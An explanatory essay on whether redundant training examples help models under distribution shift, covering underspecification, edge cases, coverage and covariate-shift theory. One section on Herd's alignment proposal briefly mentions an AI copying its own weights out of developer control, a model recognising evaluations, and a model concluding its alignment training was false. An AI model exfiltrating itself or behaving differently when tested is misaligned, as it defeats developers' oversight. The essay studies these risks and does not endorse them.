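# Do seemingly redundant training examples improve a model's behaviour on shifted inputs?

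## Training data, deployment and the question of redundant examples

Most practical machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the system's designers consider correct, such as an email with the word "spam", a picture with the word "fork", or a question to a chatbot with the reply a good assistant would give. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025), a paper on the economics of labelling, calls each example "a compact statement of intent". The phrase fits because designers seldom write down the rule they want a system to follow. Instead, they supply examples, and the training procedure searches for a rule that agrees with them. The examples are always a small sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, and some appear to add nothing to the rest. Whether those are still worth having depends on how training and testing work.

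### Fitting and testing a model

A model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. During training a computer goes through the examples in small batches. It compares the model's output f(x) for each input x with the label y, and adjusts the parameters so that the average error falls. For n examples the quantity it reduces is

(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + l(f(x₂), y₂) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

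where l, the loss function, puts a number on how bad a single output is. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, explains, this average stands in for one that nobody can usually compute, the expected loss over the whole population behind the examples. That population, with the frequency of each kind of input in it, is the training distribution.

A low average error on the training set is little evidence that a model will do well on new examples, since a flexible model can memorise the labels. Developers therefore hold some examples back and test the model on those. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

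*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, uses an invented survey to show the limits of testing a model on held-out data. A researcher picks 200 Princeton residents at random and records their height H, weekly hours of exercise E, calorie intake C and weight W. The researcher fits a line to 160 of them and tests it on the other 40. The result is W = 50 + H + 0.1C − 4E, with an average squared error of 100 on both groups, so a typical prediction misses by about 10 pounds. Because the 40 are a random sample of the town, their average error is a fair estimate of the error across all 31,000 residents, subject to chance in the sampling, as in an opinion poll. The estimate does not extend to people in Timbuktu, and it would stop applying to Princeton too if a fashion for gaining weight led everyone to eat more and exercise less, because the researcher did not fit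 or test the line on people who had changed their habits that way.

Even within the town, the average can hide a large error. Suppose the squared error is 500 for the ten residents over seven feet tall and averages 100 for everyone else. The town's average is then about 100.13, and a test sample of 40 residents will almost certainly include none of the ten.

In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, and the usual held-out test measures only this. Shifted inputs, also called out-of-distribution inputs, are inputs that a model receives after deployment and that are rare or absent in the training distribution. A training example is redundant if removing it leaves in-distribution accuracy practically unchanged, regardless of how the removal affects the model's behaviour on shifted inputs.

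### When the inputs change and when the labels change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and deployment, but a given input keeps the same chance of each label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) writes this as q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y | x) = p(y | x), where p is the training distribution and q is the deployment distribution. Its example is a model that judges the sentiment of posts on one platform and then moves to another. People may write different posts on the two platforms, but an angry post is angry on both. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a starker example, in which a classifier of cats and dogs trains on photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

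Under concept shift, the correct labelling changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, the same article can be local news for one newspaper and world news for another. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, and psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

Whether extra examples help is mainly a question about covariate shift, where the inputs change but their correct labels do not. A cartoon cat already has a correct label at training time, so a developer who thinks of cartoons can label some and add them. After a concept shift, the stored labels are wrong, and adding more examples labelled the same way reinforces the error, so developers have to collect new labels.

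Importance weighting can correct for covariate shift without new labels, but only for inputs that the training data cover. It multiplies the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the input distributions in deployment and training, so that inputs more common in deployment than in training count for more. If an input occurs in deployment but never in training, p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to.

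A story in Dive into Deep Learning shows how a useful training example can look worthless. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the patients from the students with near-perfect accuracy by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. If the startup had paid for a few dozen samples from healthy men in their seventies, they would have seemed wasted, because the score on held-out data of the original kind would have been close to 100% without them. But those samples could have helped the classifier separate the disease from old age. The same chapter mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups, which were missing from the training set. These anecdotes don't show how often such failures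 happen or how many added examples would have prevented them.

### Forks with too many tines

"In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are coarse terms, which Seth Herd refines with an example. From about 2000 to 2022, Herd worked in a lab that built neural networks as models of brain function, including one that learned to recognise common objects such as forks. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026), Herd describes possible test inputs as a map on which the training data form an island.

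If the network is trained on a set of forks seen from many angles and tested on the same forks from angles held out at random, the test stays on the island. A new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the shore, roughly where Herd places most evaluations of AI models. If the training forks have three or five tines and the test fork has four, the test fork is in a lake, because training data surround it but none match its number of tines. If the training forks have three to five tines and the test fork has two or six, it is in a bay, because its material, overall shape and lighting are familiar and only its number of tines is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table and against the light, is out at sea.

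The lake and the bay differ in which rules the training data leave open. If the forks in a training set range from three tines to five, "a handle and some tines" and "a handle and three to five tines" both fit every one. Both rules also include a four-tined fork, even if the set never contained one. Only the first includes a two-tined fork, and adding more forks with three, four or five tines won't show which rule is right. A network might still miss the four-tined fork if it had in effect stored one template with three tines and another with five. Herd expects success there only from a network that has learned the category very well.

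People also hesitate over two- and six-tined objects, which makes them edge cases, meaning examples near the boundary of a category, or with an unusual combination of features, whose correct label takes a decision. Herd's remedy for the bay is to put more edge cases into training and "to think carefully about how you want the system to classify them", which may well be the harder part. Until somebody decides whether a two-tined object counts as a fork, it has no correct label, and it makes little sense to ask whether the network got it wrong. Herd points out that a network always generalises correctly by its own internal standards and fails only relative to what people hoped for. Once the designers make a decision and stick to it, the two-tined fork becomes an ordinary case of covariate shift.

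A negative example is one labelled as not belonging to the category, such as a spoon labelled "not a fork". For a model that writes text, the equivalent is a response marked as one it should not give. A spoon is clearly not a fork, so a negative example need not be an edge case, although a spork labelled "not a fork" is both. A garden rake labelled "not a fork" has a handle and tines, so it rules out "a handle and some tines", the broad rule that classified the two-tined fork correctly.

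### Herd's proposal for alignment

The forks introduce the subject of alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Developers train chatbots mostly on everyday requests. Herd worries that a much more capable successor will one day face kinds of decisions it did not encounter in training, and that its good conduct on small tasks will not carry over to them.

Herd proposes to broaden alignment training in two ways. The first is to add kinds of decision that ordinary chat never raises. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of its developer's control to avert a disaster, or the model might realise that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways they themselves would prefer. The second is to vary the contexts in which each decision comes up, including the details,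 the length of the exchange and how much the model can reason before answering. Herd cites research from 2016 in which similar variation, in the wall textures, lighting and furniture of a simulator, greatly helped a flight system carry over to the real world.

Such training takes effort, so Herd expects the new examples to be a small proportion of the total, with most training still on the model's expected uses. The new examples might have little effect on results in a test of everyday chat, so the case for them rests on how they affect the model's behaviour on other inputs.

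When Herd wrote, it was an open question whether seemingly redundant examples improve a model's behaviour on shifted inputs. The effects "can be investigated empirically", according to the post, "but little work to date directly addresses alignment". Herd also thought that adding such examples could backfire. If a few added examples teach a model to profess one goal while its other training pushes it toward another, a model that reasons well may eventually conclude that the added examples were false.

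Readers raised two further objections in the comments. One said that Anthropic seemed to have tried this already with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the resulting model was more aware of being evaluated. Herd conceded the point, called it bad news, and guessed that the examples had been too few and too similar in form, so the model could recognise them as tests. Another reader asked what the "relevant dimensions" of a language model's inputs are. A fork's tines can be counted, so six is clearly outside a range of three to five, but a long string of text has no such scale. Herd answered that nobody really knows. This is a serious gap in the analogy, since the advice to fill in the bay assumes that developers can locate it.

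### The case for throwing data away

Labelling each added example costs money. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $416 to have people judge whether 5,000 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, about 8.3 cents a comment. They also cite a survey in which 94% of practitioners called labelling a limiting factor. More elaborate labels cost more. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) estimates that outlining a region and typing a description by hand for each of 42,404 samples would cost $18,296 at a wage of $8 an hour, or about 43 cents a sample.

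Language models have made labels cheaper, which weakens the argument from labelling costs for routine examples. Hakimi and colleagues got labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for about a tenth of a cent each, and classifiers trained on some 25,000 of them beat classifiers trained on the smaller human-labelled set. But a cheap label does not settle what the designers want in edge cases where people disagree. Human annotators in the same project agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% of the time on contested ones.

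Computing time also costs money, so developers routinely discard data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes cutting a language model's web text from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing copies and near-copies, partly because earlier research had found that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Other methods also discard examples that are not copies. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026), in *Introducing GIST*, describe a Google algorithm that picks valuable examples for a training subset while excluding any that are too similar to one already chosen. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, could drop about 90% of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with negligible loss of accuracy. These reductions are sensible by the measures their designers chose, which in the last two cases was accuracy on a standard image benchmark.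 That measure does not show how the discarded examples would have affected the model's behaviour on shifted inputs.

A driving system can score well on a random sample of driving and still fail in rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, chosen because situations like them occur less than 0.03% of the time. A system that mishandled all of these situations and nothing else would still be right more than 99.97% of the time on a random sample. Collecting rare cases only partly solves this problem. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on autonomous vehicles, explains that each rare event is unlikely, and so probably missing from the training data, but the number of different rare events is huge. Nobody can label them all, so much of the value of a labelled rare case must come from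 improving a model's behaviour on other rare cases that nobody collected.

A training example seems redundant if removing it would leave in-distribution accuracy practically unchanged. The question is when such an example improves a model's behaviour on shifted inputs, and when it makes no difference or does harm.

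## What it means for an example to be uninformative

People call a training example uninformative for at least three reasons. The learner may already have been certain of its label. Removing the example may hardly change the model's loss on the training distribution, which is what "redundant" has meant so far. Or removing it may not change the trained model at all. An example is useless for every kind of input if its label was already certain or if it has no effect on the model, but a redundant example may still be useful on shifted inputs.

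### Labels the learner could already predict

An ideal Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every rule that might be correct and revises these probabilities with each new label. After the learner sees an input x with the label y, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a rule h:

P(h | x, y) = P(h) × P(y | x, h) / P(y | x)

The denominator in Bayes' rule, P(y | x), is the probability the learner assigned to the label before seeing it. It is the average of P(y | x, h) over all the rules, weighted by P(h). If this average is 1, every rule with a non-zero P(h) must have assigned the label probability 1, because no probability can exceed 1. Dividing P(y | x, h) by P(y | x) then gives 1 for each of these rules, so P(h | x, y) = P(h) for every rule. Since the learner's beliefs do not change, its predictions stay the same on both training and shifted inputs.

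A label can still be informative when the learner is nearly certain of it. If the learner predicts a label at 99%, seeing the label provides −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, on average. The expected label provides only 0.014 bits, but the unexpected one provides 6.6. How much of this information is about which rule is right depends on where the 1% of doubt comes from. Suppose the learner gives 99% probability to the rule "a handle and some tines" and 1% to "a handle and three to five tines", and then meets a two-tined fork. The rules give opposite answers, so the label shows which one is right, and all 0.08 bits are about the rules. Now suppose instead that every rule gives the label 99% probability, because one label in a hundred is a typing error. The learner is just as unsure of the label, but learns nothing from it about which rule is right.

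*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) builds a method for choosing which inputs to label on this difference. The expected gain from labelling x is

gain(x) = H[y | x] − average over rules of H[y | x, h]

where H is entropy, the average number of bits that a label carries. The gain is largest for the input on which the remaining rules disagree most.

An example can provide a lot of information that doesn't help with the predictions a learner has to make. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, describe a learner that has to predict a smooth function between 0 and 1 but takes its measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the learner gains unlimited information about the function as a whole and almost none about its values between 0 and 1. They therefore measure how much a label is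 expected to reveal about the label of another input, drawn at random from a target distribution. A label that was already certain reveals nothing for any target, but the value of other labels can depend on the target. The label of a two-tined fork may be worth almost nothing if the target is the training distribution, where such forks are very rare, but a lot if the target is a kitchen full of them.

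A neural network's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of certainty, because a trained network amounts to one rule, not a weighted collection of rules. Even if it calls a two-tined fork a fork with 99.9% confidence, another network trained the same way might confidently disagree.

### Examples that leave the model unchanged

A support vector machine is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes where the gap on either side, called the margin, is widest. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. Deleting an example that lies farther out does not change the classifier.

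Ordinary training can tend toward the same solution. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for linear models trained by gradient descent, which reduces the loss step by step, on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. As training continues, the weights grow and every example gets a higher score, which means it lies more clearly on the correct side. An example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially with its score, so in the limit only the support vectors affect the solution. When the support vectors score 10 and another example scores 20, that example's effect is about 22,000 times smaller than a support vector's.

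Training approaches this limit very slowly, however. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so the distance left after 1,000 steps halves only after a million. Before the limit is reached, the other examples still have some effect on the solution. The proof also covers deep networks only in a restricted case, and Soudry and colleagues note that other training algorithms, such as Adam, can lead to a different solution. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular example has no effect on a large network.

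A redundant example can be a support vector. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier of cows and camels whose training pictures mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. A simplified version reduces each picture to two numbers. The animal's shape s is +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, and the background b is +5 for sand and −5 for grass. The background number is larger because the background is easier to pick up. The classifier computes the score w₁s + w₂b and answers "camel" if it is positive. A support vector machine with its boundary through zero chooses the weights with the smallest w₁² + w₂² that give every training camel a score of at least 1 and every training cow a score of at most −1.

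If every training picture shows the usual background, the solution is w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26. It classifies all of those pictures correctly, but a cow on sand scores −1/26 + 25/26 = 24/26, so the model labels it a camel. Adding a single correctly labelled cow on sand changes the solution to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the background. If one picture in 10,000 has the unusual background, this example raises in-distribution accuracy from 99.99% to 100%, and it raises accuracy from 0% to 100% on pictures where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

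### The argument for discarding redundant examples

The argument for discarding redundant examples rests on the premises that an example's value is how much it reduces loss on the training distribution, and that this loss tracks loss after deployment. If both are true, an example that barely reduces training-distribution loss has almost no value.

The second premise has good evidence behind it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on variants of two standard image datasets, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy were also more accurate on shifted inputs, whatever their architecture, training time or training set size. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a dataset of tissue images. But a correlation across models of different accuracy doesn't show how two models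 with the same in-distribution accuracy will compare after deployment. Redundant examples raise that second question, because by definition they leave in-distribution accuracy about the same.

In machine learning, this problem is usually called underspecification, after D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on shifted inputs.

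One of their simpler cases is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. More case counts from the first weeks would hardly help to tell the two apart, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

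D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the initial parameters. Their accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on normal photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The effect depended on the shift. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ImageNet.

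Under underspecification, the intended rule does as well as the shortcut on the training distribution, so extra examples could lead the model to the intended rule with little or no loss of in-distribution accuracy. In other cases, the shortcut does better on the training distribution. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and a classifier that uses the marks can score higher in-distribution than one that ignores them. Training it to ignore the marks would then lower its in-distribution accuracy.

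Later work has upheld the main finding from 2020 and made it more precise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller image classifier and separated real differences between them from chance differences due to the finite test set. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, one of the shifted test sets. The copies were almost exactly equal in-distribution and differed more under shift, though the differences were much smaller than those D'Amour and colleagues had found for pixelated photographs.

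Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models trained with different seeds agree less on rare tokens (words or pieces of words) than on common ones. Larger models moved back toward agreement late in training, but smaller ones never did, so scale may reduce the disagreement.

The widest spread comes from an artificial task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In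 each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. The median model was 89% accurate on new questions of this kind. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and the models that failed had learned the unmixed questions just as well as the models that did better.

More elaborate ways of predicting performance under shift also have limits. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested several and found that they failed when a misleading feature was strongly correlated with the label, which is when a developer would most want a warning. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on medical imaging to show that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

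The experiments with different seeds show that models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy can differ widely under shift, which refutes the second premise as a general rule. Because the training examples stayed the same, the experiments do not show that adding an example would produce one of the better models.

### When a redundant example can help

An added example improves a model's behaviour on shifted inputs only if it distinguishes between rules that differ on those inputs, the learner switches to the intended rule, and the example has enough weight in training.

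A picture of a cow on grass fits both the rule "grass means cow" and a rule based on the animal's shape, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A cow on sand does help, because it fits only the shape rule. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest test that decides between two models that agree on everything observed so far. It relates this to an older method, query-by-committee, which asks for labels on inputs where the rules that still fit the data disagree. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. A level with the coin elsewhere would have distinguished running to the right from going to the coin.

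A training example can help even if the model will never meet that input after deployment. For instance, a cow on a beach is evidence against the rule "sand means camel", so it may help the model recognise a cow in a desert. How much an example helps on other inputs varies, and can be calculated exactly for simple regression models. Some examples distinguish between rules only when combined with other examples.

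Even an example that separates the rules may not lead the learner to the intended one, because the learner can memorise it as an exception. Suppose the added cow on sand also has a distinctive mark that no other picture has, recorded as a third number with the value 10. The support vector machine now gives a weight of 2/27 to shape, 5/27 to background and −5/27 to the mark. Training produces these weights because they classify every training picture correctly and the sum of their squares is about 0.07, against 1 for the rule that uses shape alone. A new cow on sand without the mark scores 23/27, so the machine again labels it a camel.

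As the number of marked cows on sand grows, each with its own mark, training favours memorising them less. In this toy example, the model misclassifies a new cow on sand if the training set has fewer than 24 marked ones. With 24, the new cow scores exactly zero, and with 25 or more the model classifies it correctly, however many ordinary pictures the training set contains. Variety among the added examples can therefore matter more than their share of the data.

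Bayat and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their setting, the background matches the animal in most training pictures, and each picture may also have random features of its own. Without these random features, a linear model learns to rely on the animal. With enough of them, and a background that is easy enough to learn, the model memorises the pictures where the background doesn't match and still relies on the background for new pictures. The model classifies every training picture correctly in both cases, so training accuracy can't be used to tell whether it relies on the animal or the background.

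A model's earlier training can also make an example uninformative. Yang and Park trained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Once the maps had formed, further training on the missing relations did not merge them. In all 25 runs, accuracy on mixed questions stayed in the range of the models that had failed. Models did improve when they were trained to match the internal representations of another model that had seen both groups together from the start.

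The last condition concerns an example's weight in the loss. In an average over n examples, each one counts for 1/n, so the others can outweigh it for a long time. Suppose the classifier with two numbers per picture and no marks is trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, from zero weights with a step size of 0.1. If one picture in 10,000 has the unusual background, the classifier gets all the ordinary pictures right after a single step but needs roughly 270,000 steps to get the cow on sand right. If the share is one in 100, it needs about 1,600. A developer who stopped training when in-distribution accuracy levelled off would stop long before the classifier got the rare picture right. This is a difficulty for the proposal in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, whose new examples would be a small proportion of the training data.

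Changing how much weight each training example gets can help without any new examples. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Bayat and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 95.6% accuracy on average but only 47.2% on its worst group of portraits. GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached 93.1% on average and 88.3% on its worst group. But GroupDRO requires a group label for each training example, so someone must first identify the feature that might mislead the model.

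### A duplicate, a rare case and a wrong label

An exact duplicate of an ordinary example does not help a learner choose between rules. A Bayesian learner that knows it is a copy was already certain of its label, and for a support vector machine it repeats a requirement that the solution already meets. Copying a rare example can matter because it increases the example's weight. In the version without marks, a hundred copies of the one cow on sand would cut the training needed from about 270,000 steps to about 1,600. But if the cow has a distinctive mark, all the copies share it, and memorising a hundred copies is as easy as memorising one. In the limit, the support vector machine would still misclassify a new cow on sand, whereas 25 different marked cows would have corrected the error.

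A rare edge case, such as a two-tined wooden fork labelled "fork", separates the broad rule about tines from the narrow one. It can still fail to help if the network keeps the narrow rule and memorises this fork as an exception, or if the fork contributes too little to the loss to matter before training ends. Several two-tined forks of different materials and shapes would be more likely to help than one. None would be much use if the model were only used on forks with three to five tines.

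A mislabelled edge case can do harm in the same way, because it distinguishes between the rules but supports the wrong one. Giving it more weight increases the harm. If somebody labels the cow on sand "camel", the support vector machine's solution becomes w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/5. The classifier still gets every ordinary picture right, but its output no longer depends on the animal.

Memorising wrong labels as exceptions can still harm a model's predictions on other inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every label, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on shifted inputs. With clean labels, models with higher in-distribution accuracy did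 better under shift. This positive relationship also held, though less strongly, among models that had not fully fitted the corrupted labels.

The proposed explanation is that a model fits a wrong label by giving weight to features unrelated to the task. This may barely reduce accuracy on the training distribution, but it causes errors when those features change. In a simulation with a linear model, adding more data with the same proportion of wrong labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because the number of wrong labels also grew. Corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, and a single wrong label among thousands should do far less harm, unless a developer has given it extra weight because they think it is a valuable edge case.

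## How much of the deployment inputs the training data covers

Coverage is how well the training data represent the inputs, or the directions of variation, that matter after deployment. A single cow on sand could correct the toy classifier because the other training pictures had poor coverage: they all varied the animal and the background together. The crudest check is whether a deployment input can occur in training at all. A finer check is how much more often it occurs in deployment than in training, and the finest is whether the training data vary in the same directions as the deployment inputs.

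### Support and the density ratio

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. If developers train a classifier only on photographs, cartoons lie outside the support of its training distribution. Spoons are likewise outside the support if developers train a fork detector only on forks.

Knowing only that an input is inside the support is of little use. An input with a probability of one in a million is inside it, but a training set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of not containing that input. Almost no photograph or long text occurs twice in exactly the same form. A model therefore has to generalise from similar inputs, and we can't tell from the support which inputs it will treat as similar.

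The density ratio is the weight q(x)/p(x) from importance weighting, which compares how common an input is in deployment and in training. Importance weighting becomes noisy when this ratio is large. Suppose 5 of 10,000 training examples are edge cases, while half of all deployment inputs are. Each edge case gets a weight of 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000, and each ordinary example gets about 0.5. The five edge cases then count for as much as the other 9,995 examples together, and one wrong label among them carries a tenth of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is

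(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here comes to about 20. The developer has 10,000 examples, but the weighted average is roughly as noisy as an average over 20. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, call the sample sizes that weighting needs "very unrealistic".

### A regression with two features

A small regression shows what directions of variation add. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁. There are 10,000 ordinary training points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so x₁ and x₂ always agree. There are also k edge cases at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where they disagree. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

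sum of squared errors + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The second term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and λ is 10 here.

The calculation is easier in terms of the model's predictions. Let a = w₁ + w₂, the prediction at (1, 1), and b = w₁ − w₂, the prediction at (1, −1). The correct answer at both points is 1. At the opposite points, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), the predictions and the answers both change sign, so the squared errors are the same. Since w₁² + w₂² = (a² + b²)/2, the quantity to minimise is

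10,000(1 − a)² + k(1 − b)² + 5a² + 5b²

No term contains both a and b, so each has its own separate minimum. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

a = 20,000/(20,000 + 10) ≈ 0.9995

b = 2k/(2k + 10)

| Edge cases (k) | Prediction at (1, 1) | Squared error at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) | Squared error at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9995 | 0.00000025 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 0.00000025 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
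| 50 | 0.9995 | 0.00000025 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 0.9995 | 0.00000025 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Without edge cases, the penalty makes the model give x₁ and x₂ equal weights, each just under 0.5. The resulting prediction works when x₁ and x₂ agree, but the two terms cancel to zero when they disagree. Adding fifty edge cases moves the weights to about 0.95 and 0.05. The error on ordinary points is the same for every number of edge cases k, so a developer who tested only on ordinary points would conclude that the edge cases were redundant.

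More copies of (1, 1) never help at (1, −1), because the number of ordinary points does not appear in the formula for b. They can do harm if the program minimises the average error plus a fixed penalty, as many do, because λ then effectively grows with the size of the training set. If λ rises from 10 to 1,000 as the ordinary points increase from 10,000 to a million, the prediction from 50 edge cases falls from 0.91 to 0.09.

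Weighting can greatly increase the effect of a few edge cases. Giving each of k = 5 edge cases a weight of 1,000 raises the prediction at (1, −1) from 0.5 to 0.999, though only because these labels contain no errors. Weighting can't help when k = 0, because the training data then contains no edge cases.

The edge cases also help at points unlike any in the training set. The point (3, −1) equals (1, 1) plus twice (1, −1), so the model predicts a + 2b there. The correct answer is 3, and the model predicts 1.0 without edge cases and 2.8 with 50 of them. This point is outside the support and its density ratio is infinite, but the training data vary in both of the directions that make it up. This directional coverage can make predictions accurate outside the support because both the model and the true rule are linear.

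### When ordinary training is enough

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For linear regression with normally distributed noise, it is the same as minimising squared error. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that under certain conditions it needs no correction for covariate shift. The main condition is that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and labels. With enough data, the model's expected loss in deployment then exceeds the best possible by about

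trace(I_deploy × I_train⁻¹) / n

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training examples. They also proved that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

I_train and I_deploy are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information the labels provide about each direction in the parameters. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, they measure how much the inputs vary in each direction. The trace is roughly the sum, over all directions, of the variation in deployment inputs divided by the variation in training inputs. It is large when deployment inputs vary a lot in a direction where training inputs hardly vary.

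In the two-feature regression, suppose the labels are noisy, there is no penalty, and every deployment input is at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The formula then gives 1/k, which depends only on the number of edge cases and not on the 10,000 ordinary points. With no edge cases, I_train has no inverse, so the theorem does not apply.

A shift in the inputs can raise this measure far less than it raises the density ratio. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with ten independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the centre of the distribution moves 10 units between training and deployment. The trace rises from 10 to 110, so the developer needs about 11 times as many training examples for the same accuracy. The density ratio at the new centre is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which would make importance weighting impractical.

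If no parameter setting gives the true relation, plain maximum likelihood can give the wrong answer however much data it has. For instance, a straight line fitted to a curve follows whichever part of the curve has most of the training points. Weighting can make the line follow the part that matters in deployment, but Ge and colleagues' guarantee for this method requires a limit on the density ratio.

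Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Even if they are right, the theorem also requires the training data to determine every parameter and the loss to have a single minimum. Underspecification violates these conditions, so the theorem offers little reassurance about a large network whose training data contain a shortcut.

### Why some further assumption is necessary

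Without assumptions about the model or the overlap between training and deployment inputs, covariate shift alone does not guarantee that a model will do well on deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show this with an example whose inputs are closely and evenly spaced marks on a line from 0 to 1. The available rules are thresholds, which give the label 1 to everything left of some point and the label 0 to everything right of it. Training inputs fall only on the odd-numbered marks and all have the label 0, while deployment inputs fall only on the even-numbered marks and all have the label 1.

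No input occurs in both training and deployment, so no input changes its label and covariate shift holds. The two distributions also look almost identical, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each. A threshold rule can fit either distribution perfectly, but the rule that best fits the training data gets nearly every deployment input wrong.

The general theorem concerns three assumptions: covariate shift holds, the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, and a single rule in the learner's class does well on both. Earlier work had shown that the last two together are enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift plus only one of those two is not enough, whatever learning algorithm the developer uses. Their proof uses two labellings that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input. A learner that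 has only labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs receives the same data under either labelling. Whatever rule it returns, that rule's error rates on deployment inputs under the two labellings add up to 100%, so the rule must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

Giving every missing point a tiny probability in training would formally satisfy the support condition, but the outcome would not change, because a finite sample would almost never include those points.

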